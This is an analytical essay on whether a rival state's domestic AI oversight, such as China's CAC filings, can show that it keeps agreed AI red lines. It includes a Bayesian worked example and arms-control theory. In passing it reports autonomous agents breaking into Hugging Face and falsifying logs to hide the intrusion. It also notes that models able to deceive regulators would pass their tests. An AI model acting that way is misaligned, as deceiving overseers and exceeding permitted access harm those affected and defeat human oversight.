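# Relying on a rival state's domestic AI oversight as evidence that it keeps to agreed red lines

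## Red lines, direct inspection and the indirect alternative

A red line for artificial intelligence is an agreed limit on what an AI system may do or be able to do. Common candidates are helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction and self-copying without permission. Two rival states that agree on such limits each need a way to learn whether the other keeps to them. The obvious way is direct access, in which one state, or inspectors it accepts, tests the other's models or inspects its facilities. States may well refuse that. The alternative is indirect assurance, which is evidence of compliance from the rival's own domestic oversight: the laws, regulators, testing institutes and auditors through which a state supervises the AI developers on its territory.

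The rivals that matter most here are the United States and China. By late November 2026 the two governments had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not signed an agreement on red lines. The red lines under discussion come mostly from scientists.

### The limits proposed in Beijing

The best-known list is the work of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed the statement that came out of it, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and some British government officials. In IDAIS's *Consensus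 Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories named five limits and called the list non-exhaustive:

- **Replication and improvement.** A system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and assists. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** A system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
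- **Weapons.** A system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system must not have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** A system must not have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

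These limits are behaviour-based, meaning they concern what a system does or could do rather than its size or computing power. Their wording varies, which affects what evidence is needed to check them. The entries on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, which a tester can look for in a laboratory before the model's release. The entry on power seeking forbids conduct, and a model that behaves well for a week of tests may behave differently over months of use. The weapons entry concerns the model's effect on other people, so a tester has to compare what they can do with and without the model.

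The red lines also use words of degree, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", that somebody has to interpret. In the summer of 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters reports. Whether the break-in crossed the cyberattack line depends on how serious one judges the harm to be, and whether the false logs crossed the deception line depends on what counts as misleading people "consistently". An American and a Chinese regulator could study the same episode and disagree in good faith. The Beijing signatories recognized this difficulty and asked for methods that would make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

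Evidence that the other red lines are being kept depends on the red line against deception, because a model that can fool its regulator will pass the regulator's tests even if it crosses the other lines. Any resulting clearance (a domestic authority's finding that a model or developer meets its requirements) misleads the home government as much as the foreign one.

The scientists also took their list to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. That response was not a commitment, and Chinese experts do not all favour fixed lines. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, would replace them with graded levels of risk and response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers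 a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic but thinks mutually acceptable red lines will be key, at least in that area, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

A foreign government would have more to check under a graded scheme than under a single fixed line. With a fixed line, it only needs to learn from the regulator whether the model crossed it. With grades, it needs to know which grade the regulator assigned, where the regulator drew the boundaries between grades, and whether the response required for that grade followed. But under a graded scheme the government could learn of a worrying model before its abilities reached the worst level, which a single line doesn't allow.

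### Who does the checking in the scientists' plans

Although their subject was international, the Beijing signatories gave most of the work to national authorities. They wanted governments to immediately start registering domestic models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that each government would know about the most advanced AI within its borders and have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. Domestic regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. The plan's only international check was an audit of each country's regulations, and countries that passed would gain access to global markets. The statement gives the auditors no explicit mandate to test models.

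The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), more explicitly requires developers to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. For models above a set level of capability, developers would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The participants also wanted early-warning thresholds, set at levels of ability where a model may be approaching a red line. Models below these thresholds would get lighter testing, so oversight would be partly graded by ability,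 with the red lines still as the upper limit.

The Venice participants asked states to work towards recognising each other's safety frameworks. This is in effect indirect assurance, because one state accepts the findings of another state's system. They also proposed an international body to bring the national authorities together, which they said could in time adopt verification methods to enforce what each country does at home.

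The Venice plan called for research into techniques with which a state could check a developer's test results, and said that in the future such techniques "may also allow states to verify safety-related claims made by other states". Candidates included independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips. The plan therefore has a complete route for a developer to give proof to its home government, but in 2024 the methods for one government to give proof to another were still being researched.

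Later appeals repeated the demand for red lines. Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" on the sidelines of the World AI Conference in July 2025, which AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* summarizes as a call for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal to governments, asks for an international agreement on lines that are "clear and verifiable". The word "verifiable" doesn't specify who gets to verify, which is the main difficulty.

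### Why states resist direct access

Secrecy is one reason, because anyone who tests a model closely learns something about how its makers built it, and anyone who obtains its weights (the trained parameters) has the model itself. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks can run without exposing weights or trade secrets.

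American conduct in 2026 suggests how strong the reluctance is. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the American company Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company kept the model from the public, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable, but as of July only approved American users could have the more capable Mythos 5. If the US government won't let Chinese institutions use a model, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors test it with the safeguards off.

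China's objection is partly about who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China also reported, wrote that China would not accept a passive role in review or compliance frameworks that the United States had set unilaterally. But she favoured sharing methods of model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), provided the sharing was mutual.

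Inspection would be difficult even for willing states. An arms inspector can count missiles, but Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* calls it "quite another" thing to count algorithms, let alone discern everything an algorithm can do. Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a fairly clear line between power stations and weapons. But the same AI model can advance medical research and help someone cause mass death, so an inspector checking for dangerous uses would also see the valuable ones.

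Models with published weights are an important exception. Anyone can download and test them, so an American laboratory needs no permission from Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source. But this access begins only when a model is released, and it doesn't extend to models that a company keeps on its own servers or that an army has commissioned.

### From developer to regulator to rival government

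A hypothetical case shows what a government must believe to rely on indirect assurance. Suppose the United States and China have agreed that no model may substantially help anyone design a biological weapon. A Chinese company finishes a new model and plans to sell it as an online service while keeping the weights private.

The company's staff run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. They ask the model several hundred questions about pathogens, find that it refuses nearly all of them, and write a report. They know, but leave out of the report, that an earlier version answered many of the same questions well before the company trained it to refuse, and that this version is still on the company's servers.

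The regulator receives the report along with any other documents its rules require. It might only read them, but suppose it is diligent and also puts its own questions to the finished model. The model refuses to answer, and the regulator issues a clearance.

Washington now sees a model's name, a date and a favourable result. To conclude from this that China is keeping to the agreement, American officials have to believe quite a lot:

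- the regulator tested for the agreed limit, and applied a similar threshold;
- its testers had the skill to find the ability if it was there;
- they looked at every version that matters;
- nobody has altered the model since;
- the regulator would have reported a bad result.

In the hypothetical case, the regulator's clearance is accurate for the one version it examined, but a dangerous earlier version also exists. American inspectors with direct access could have asked for that version, but only if they knew or guessed that it existed, so direct access also has gaps.

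In this case, the company was responsible for the omission. A company breach is one in which a developer crosses a red line without its government's knowledge or against its wishes, and a competent regulator has every reason to look for it. A state-backed breach, which the government orders, funds or tolerates, is a different problem, because the regulator answers to the government that wants the breach. Beijing would face the same difficulty with findings from CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, and would have to wonder what Washington had kept out of them.

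### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official AI talks between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024 and then stopped. Two years later, the Geneva meeting was still their only intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the American side sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade.

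In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the closest the two states had come to a shared red line, but the statement contained little. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway. Such a statement needs no verification, because neither side gave anything up in exchange for it.

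Talks resumed in 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed with Xi to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, a narrower purpose than restraining the two states.

American experts then disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Each government would need evidence that the other was complying. MacCarthy and Schonander argued against any such bargain. They preferred what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side shares its testing and safety methods and then does what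 it thinks right at home, and they would postpone red lines until some trust had returned. This approach involves no promises to check, but each side would learn a good deal about how the other tests its models, which would be useful if they made promises later.

Events have stayed closer to the parallel approach. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng touched on AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"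 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). There was no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Even the incident channel depends on domestic oversight. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents.

The plan most relevant to indirect assurance came in Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If the exchange happens, American officials would have a better idea of what Chinese safety tests can detect, and Chinese officials would learn the same about American tests. Bessent did not offer to share the test results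 for any particular model, or to give access to the model itself.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer.

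No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. So far as press accounts show, no public text creates a means of verifying anything the two countries have agreed on AI since 2024. An international means of verification does not look close either. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and an inspectorate with access to both countries' laboratories would clearly fit that description.

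## How much a clearance from a rival's regulator can prove

With no inspectorate in prospect, the United States and China would have to judge each other's compliance largely by what each other's regulators find. How much a clearance proves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clearance is if the rival complies than if it does not. A regulator that would clear 95% of compliant developers and 5% of violators gives a ratio of 19, which is strong evidence. If it would clear 95% of both, the ratio is 1, and a foreign government learns nothing from its clearances, even if the regulator's staff are careful and honest.

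### Five conditions

A clearance is evidence only if a breach would have made it less likely. The assumptions that American officials had to make in the hypothetical Chinese case can be put as general conditions, with one more about how the finding travels:

- The regulator's rules cover the red line.
- The regulator is able to test for it.
- The regulator sees the models that matter.
- The regulator would report a breach if it found one.
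- The finding reaches the rival government unaltered.

If any one of these fails completely, the other four don't help.

Coverage is the easiest to check from abroad, because most regulations are public. If two states have agreed on a line against biological weapons, but the law in one of them only requires the regulator to look for fraud and illegal content, a model can pass every test in the law and still cross the line. Coverage is harder to judge when the law uses a stand-in for the red line, such as a limit on computing power or a maximum score on a test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that even if such a limit were verified perfectly, somebody would still have to show that models within it are safe enough.

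Skill in testing is harder to judge. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages and warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. When testers find a dangerous ability, it is usually real, but when they find none, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. A regulator that relies on weak tests will therefore clear dangerous models as well as safe ones.

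Even a flawless test gives no evidence about a model that nobody submitted. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the AI work a state has declared follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work. A clearance helps only with the first. The developer might also swap the model after the test, and Scher and Thiergart count making sure that testers have the right model among the main difficulties.

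A regulator that does find a breach then has to report it, which may annoy a powerful company or the regulator's own superiors. The report may then pass through a foreign ministry, a translator and a security service that removes passages before it reaches the rival government. Along the way, a long report with a serious reservation near the end can be reduced to the single word "passed". If a government forwards only the favourable findings, its rival can't tell a model that failed from one that nobody tested.

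Small weaknesses add up, because a breach has to get through all five stages to become visible. Purely as an illustration, if each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 33% of breaches (0.8 to the fifth power) would reach the rival as bad news. To raise that to 70%, each condition would have to hold about 93% of the time.

### Whose breach it is

Whether a regulator would report a breach depends above all on who is behind it.

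A company that breaches a red line threatens its own government. If a developer's model helps terrorists or copies itself onto other people's computers, the developer's compatriots are likely to be among the victims. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. It is hard to see what Washington would gain from such an incident. A foreign government therefore doesn't have to believe in the regulator's goodwill, as long as it believes that the other state wants to control its own companies, which both China and the United States plainly do.

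A government that wants to catch a breach may still prefer to fix it quietly rather than tell a rival, because a report would embarrass it or reveal a weakness that others could exploit. The incident channel the two presidents agreed on in September might solve only part of this problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A dangerous ability that testers find in a laboratory, before it has hurt anyone, would not qualify.

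A regulator can hide a state-backed breach without lying. The forbidden model may be in a military laboratory that the regulator has no right to enter, so its clearances of commercial models are accurate but irrelevant. Or the regulator may suspect a breach but have orders not to ask about it. Officials may also lie, as Soviet officials did about their country's biological weapons programme, and all three situations look identical from abroad.

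A company's breach can become a state-backed one. If a regulator discovers that a company's model can plan and carry out serious cyberattacks on its own and informs the ministry, the ministry might decide that such a model would be useful. The regulator may then issue a clearance that it would otherwise have refused. This risk is greatest for abilities that governments want for themselves. Intelligence services have an obvious use for automated cyberattacks, but it's hard to think of one that wants a model that deceives its own designers. The same regulator can therefore be quite credible on the red line against deception and much less credible on the one against cyberattacks.

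Some limits cover actions that companies don't take. Under the military understanding from Shenzhen, for example, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", in Bessent's words as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Only armed forces carry out such actions, so any breach would be state-backed. A clearance from a civilian regulator is therefore no evidence of compliance with this limit, however good the regulator's tests are.

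### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how much the difference between the two kinds of breach matters. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Before seeing any clearance, a government is 80% confident that its rival complies. It divides the remaining 20% equally between a company breach and a state-backed breach. If the rival complies, the regulator issues a clearance with probability 0.95, since even good regulators sometimes raise false alarms. If a company is in breach, the probability is 0.30, because the regulator catches seven in ten such breaches. If the breach is state-backed, the probability is again 0.95, because the state makes everything look normal.

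The regulator issues a clearance. The government multiplies its prior belief in each case by the probability of a clearance in that case, which gives 0.76 for compliance, 0.03 for a company breach and 0.095 for a state-backed breach. The three products add up to 0.885, and dividing each by that total gives the new beliefs.

| Situation | Belief before | Probability of a clearance | Belief after |
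|---|---|---|---|
| The rival complies | 80% | 0.95 | 85.9% |
| Company breach | 10% | 0.30 | 3.4% |
| State-backed breach | 10% | 0.95 | 10.7% |

The clearance raises the probability of compliance only from 80% to about 86%. It cuts the probability of a company breach by about two thirds, but the probability of a state-backed breach rises slightly, because the clearance is evidence only against a company breach. State-backed breaches make up about 76% of the remaining risk.

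Better tests wouldn't change this much. If the regulator caught every company breach, belief in compliance would reach only 88.9%. Repeated clearances can't raise it above that level either. Four in a row would bring it to 88.8%, and even that assumes that a violating company faces a fresh 70% risk of discovery each time, when in practice a test that missed something once will often miss it again. By contrast, halving the probability that a state-backed breach gets a clearance would bring belief to 90.7% after one clearance from the original, imperfect regulator. A government that wants its clearances to reassure a rival should therefore work first on showing that its regulator could expose the state, and only then on improving the tests.

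A refusal would be more informative than a clearance. If the regulator declined to clear the developer, belief in compliance would fall from 80% to about 35%, and the most likely explanation, at 61%, would be a breach by the company. A regulator that publishes its refusals gives foreigners much better information than one that publishes only its approvals, and it also shows that it can refuse. But a state that wanted to build a reputation for honesty could let its regulator refuse a few unimportant companies while protecting the programme it cared about.

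The 86% depends on the starting figures, which are guesses. A government that began with 50% confidence and divided the rest equally between suspicion of companies and suspicion of the state would end at about 60%. The 76% share would be the same, because it depends on how the government divides its suspicion. If all of the suspicion is about the state, as with the military understanding, the clearance does not change the government's confidence.

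### Can institutions bind their own government?

The 0.95 for state-backed breaches assumes that nobody inside the country can stop or expose the government. In some countries, courts, legislators, journalists and officials with a conscience might. If another state could count on them to do so, a state-backed breach would be riskier and a clearance would be stronger evidence of compliance.

Social scientists call this credible commitment. A promise is credible if the person who made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, and institutions can create that loss. In the usual example, public debt, a king who can cancel his debts at will has to pay more to borrow than one who needs the consent of a parliament that includes his creditors. Those creditors can protect themselves because they have power inside the state. A foreign rival has no seats in the other country's parliament,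 so it depends on groups there that want the red line kept for their own reasons.

Courts are probably most useful against breaches by companies. Independent judges can uphold a regulator's refusal when a rich developer challenges it, or force an inactive regulator to do what the law requires. They can do little about a secret state programme, because someone who knows about it has to bring a case, and the government will resist handing over classified records.

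Legislatures have better tools, since they can question officials and control budgets. But members who learn about secret programmes usually have to keep them secret, and they may well approve of them. An opposition party has a motive to embarrass the government, but it will hesitate if the scandal is that the government gained an advantage over a feared rival.

Whistleblowers and the press can act without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification and regard them as relatively simple and ready to use. But they call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of exposing it, and they decide independently, a group of 20 will keep the secret 82% of the time, and a group of 500 less than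 1% of the time. These figures overstate the chance of exposure, since governments choose people for secret work partly for their loyalty, and colleagues influence each other. Still, a breach that needs a large staff for years is more likely to be exposed than one in which a small team removes the safeguards from an existing model. Legal protection also affects that 1% chance, and a law that protects people who report fraud may exclude those who reveal military secrets.

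### Audience costs, in democracies and elsewhere

Exposure only deters a government that would suffer from it. Research on this question has mostly been about threats. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon set out the idea of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. Leaders who would suffer this damage are less likely to bluff, so opponents have more reason to believe them. Many scholars took this to mean that democracies are more credible than dictatorships, because voters can punish a leader and a dictator's subjects mostly can't.

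Jessica Weeks challenged that conclusion in 2008, as *Keep Your Enemies Closer* recounts. In her view, leaders face audience costs if a domestic group is able and willing to remove them and disapproves of backing down, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. The group doesn't have to be the electorate. Soviet party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their positions afterwards. A personal ruler who controls the secret police and appointments has no such audience, since potential plotters can't talk to each other safely and would lose power along with him.

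Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She treated it as a sign of credibility when the target of a threat or use of force did not respond with military action. After accounting for factors such as relative power and distance, she estimated that targets responded about 27% of the time to both established democracies and single-party states, compared with about 48% for personalist dictatorships and 44% for new democracies. This evidence suggests that the important difference is whether anyone can remove the leader.

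*Keep Your Enemies Closer* agrees that audience costs exist outside democracies but attributes them to legislatures, arguing that competition for seats is enough to produce them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a free press, the rules for appointing or removing the executive, and a history of rivalry all matter in addition to the type of regime. In disputes over territory, democratic challengers seem to do no better than others and often do worse. Weeks's measure is also open to doubt, because her data include uses of force without a prior threat, and a government may have reasons for not shooting back other than believing its opponent.

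All of this research concerns public threats, and the argument is much weaker for secret violations. Everyone can see a leader back down, but nobody at home can punish a hidden breach until somebody reveals it. Even then, it is far from certain that the audience would disapprove. American voters who learned that their government had secretly built a better cyberweapon than China's might be relieved. In a one-party state, the people who could punish the leader may be the ones who approved the programme. Domestic punishment is likely to be most severe where citizens fear the forbidden technology itself, for example a system that its own makers might lose control of.

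The fact that the United States holds competitive elections and China does not is too little reason, then, to trust American clearances and dismiss Chinese ones. Weeks's results give some reason to think that a collective party leadership can hold its leader to public commitments. But foreign observers disagree about whether China's leadership is still collective enough for that, and her third requirement was that foreigners can tell. In the United States, journalists and opposition politicians can publish what they find, which makes long, large and unpopular violations harder to hide. This helps much less in exposing a small classified project that both parties support.

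### What a determined state can spend

Arms control experts usually plan for a violator who tries hard. Scher and Thiergart apply this to AI, assuming that governments play a major part in developing it and that the benefits of breaking an agreement may look very large. A state might therefore spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and possibly billions more on defeating verification. It would have some of the world's best hackers and physical possession of the chips that foreigners want to monitor.

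One proposed standard for verification against a government spending billions on a secret programme is that it should make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, a clearance from the government's own regulator is almost no obstacle. The government can easily have an official sign a false certificate, and it doesn't need to if the regulator is unaware of the programme and issues the clearance in good faith.

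Scher and Thiergart also warn against confusing what companies do now to save money with what a state could do. This matters for regulators because their experience comes from companies. A company normally trains a large model in a few big data centres because that is efficient, so a regulator may learn to look there. A state that wants to hide the training can accept the extra expense of spreading it over many small sites, so the regulator's experience with ordinary developers would be a poor guide to what it should look for.

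Self-reporting can still be useful. Many of the mechanisms in their report begin with a claim by the monitored state, such as a list of its data centres and the number of chips in each, which inspectors then check by visiting and counting. The verifier never assumes that the list is true, but it has something definite to check, and if the state has left something out, others can prove that it lied. A clearance could play the same role if it names the model, the version, the tests and the results, because a rival can compare these details with what it learns by other means. If the regulator states only that a developer meets the requirements, a rival can hardly find evidence to contradict it.

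They add that even measures well short of the ideal may be useful, especially in combination. But combining measures only helps when they fail for different reasons. If three agencies of the same government each clear a model, and there is a 0.95 probability that all three would clear it during a state-backed breach, the second and third clearances add almost no evidence against such a breach. One clearance together with a foreign intelligence estimate is stronger evidence than the three clearances, because the violator doesn't control both sources.

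The threat model is deliberately severe and fits company breaches poorly. A company can deceive a regulator, but it can't order the police to keep inspectors out or threaten a whistleblower with a trial for treason. The paper recommends separate work on domestic regulation and less capable adversaries. Its standard should therefore be applied only to state-backed breaches, where a clearance deserves very little weight as evidence. It doesn't settle how much weight a clearance deserves as evidence about company breaches.

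### Why not simply ask for more?

If clearances prove so little, a state could demand its rival's underlying test results, then access to the testers, then to the laboratories. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tends to fail because information that shows whether a state is keeping a promise often also shows how to defeat that state.

In the model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. In each period the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. Investing costs something and succeeds with a certain probability. The monitoring state may detect the investment, and is more likely to if the first state is open. Openness can mean inspections, overflights or voluntary reports, so indirect assurance is one of its milder forms.

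A deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating not worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own arms. If the first requires more transparency than the second allows, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

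The transparency requirement has a simple mathematical form. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, τ the chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, S the value that the deal creates and that a cheater would forfeit, G what a successful cheater gains compared with being caught and punished, and k the cost of trying. If future periods count almost as much as the present, cheating doesn't pay as long as

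[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. In an invented example where λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 0.5, a gain of 20 requires a detection rate of about 6%, and a gain of 60 requires 50%. How much monitoring a deal needs depends on how much a cheater could gain, but the monitoring never has to be perfect.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with several cases, of which Iraq is the most striking. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies found little direct evidence of active programmes before the 2003 invasion, but this did not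 reassure them. Iraq had been good at hiding things before, so they would have expected to find little whether or not the programmes were active. In the terms used here, the absence of evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on warships to be easier to monitor from outside than agreements on cyberweapons of similar importance, since a warship is large and doesn't look like anything else. AI is an awkward case for their theory because it has so many civilian uses.

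The dilemma is worse for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with a state where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspections endanger the closed state more, because they could reveal many other things it hides. If that is right, closed states, whose clearances most need outside support, also have the most to lose by allowing it.

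Political suspicion makes this worse. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion article, notes that an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way of containing China's technological rise. A government this suspicious will read a request for more detailed test reports as an attempt to collect intelligence, which it sometimes will be.

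Indirect assurance is attractive because it puts little at risk. A state can publish a clearance without revealing weights, methods or locations. But in the model, openness is valuable because it raises the chance of detection, and a regulator that would never report its own government does not raise that chance. When a state backs the breach, a clearance is safe to publish mainly because it leaves out everything a rival could use, including evidence of the violation.

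### When weak evidence is enough

Whether a government should keep its side of an agreement depends on what it stands to gain and lose as well as on how confident it is that the rival is complying, so it doesn't always need strong evidence. If it gains one unit when the rival complies and loses four when it is deceived, it should be indifferent at 80% confidence. At 86%, it could accept a loss of about six units. In the worked example, a clearance raises confidence from 80% to 86%, so it changes the right decision only if the loss from being deceived is between four and about six times the gain. If the loss is smaller than that, the government should go ahead even without a clearance, and if it is larger, a clearance isn't enough to justify going ahead.

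How much a state can rely on a rival's regulator depends heavily on how dangerous an undetected breach would be. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs make little difference to a state that already faces a hundred. Some AI limits might be like the limit of a hundred. If both countries have strong cyber defences and several companies with similar models, one unreported model that slightly exceeds the agreed level may not matter much. But a secret model that could disable a rival's defences would be so dangerous that no sensible government would stake its security on a foreign regulator's assurance that none exists.

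Weak evidence can also suffice where both governments would want the rule even without an agreement, as with the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. A ban on models that copy themselves without permission could be another such case, since a state gains little from a system it can't control. In the worked example, a shared interest moves suspicion from the state to its companies. If belief in compliance stays at 80%, but 19% goes to a company breach and only 1% to a state-backed one, the same regulator's clearance raises belief in compliance to about 92% instead of 86%. Clearance from a regulator that caught every company breach would raise it to nearly 99%, so better tests are worth investing in here.

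The Korea Times article recommends something similar for the talks between Washington and Beijing. It rejects both trust and a large package deal, and recommends only enough visibility into each side's fears and safety work to keep either from using suspicion to justify recklessness. Domestic regulators can provide much of that visibility. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calm periods, but cautions that mutual interests can be too simple a basis for it.

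The caution is justified, because a state can only infer that its rival shares its interest, and a rival that planned to cheat would claim to share it too. A shared interest can also change. At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Two years later Xi was calling for AI to remain under human control. If a government's view of the danger can shift that far in one direction, it can shift back, particularly once someone finds a way to gain a military advantage from a forbidden ability. The regulator would still issue the same clearances, but they would no longer be enough to rely on.

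## What China's filings and safety assessments examine and reveal

Companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online services and AI. Once the service is cleared, they have to show the model's name and filing number in the app or on the product page. Foreigners see little else of the process. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the agencies behind the US–China talks, calls this system China's primary clearance mechanism for generative AI. The filing number's value as evidence that China keeps to agreed red lines depends on what the company and the CAC do before the service is cleared.

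### Which services have to file

The older of China's two similarly named procedures is algorithm filing, which began in March 2022 with a regulation on recommendation algorithms. The regulation covers algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Companies have to file an algorithm and assess its safety if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", roughly meaning it could influence what many people think or do. In January 2023 the government extended the duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people.

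The newer procedure covers generative AI services, under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. A company that has developed or fine-tuned its own model, or that runs one independently, must file with the national CAC. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed only needs to register with the local cyberspace office. Sabio (2026) explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, that offering a model to customers through an API also counts as a public service. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation applies here too.

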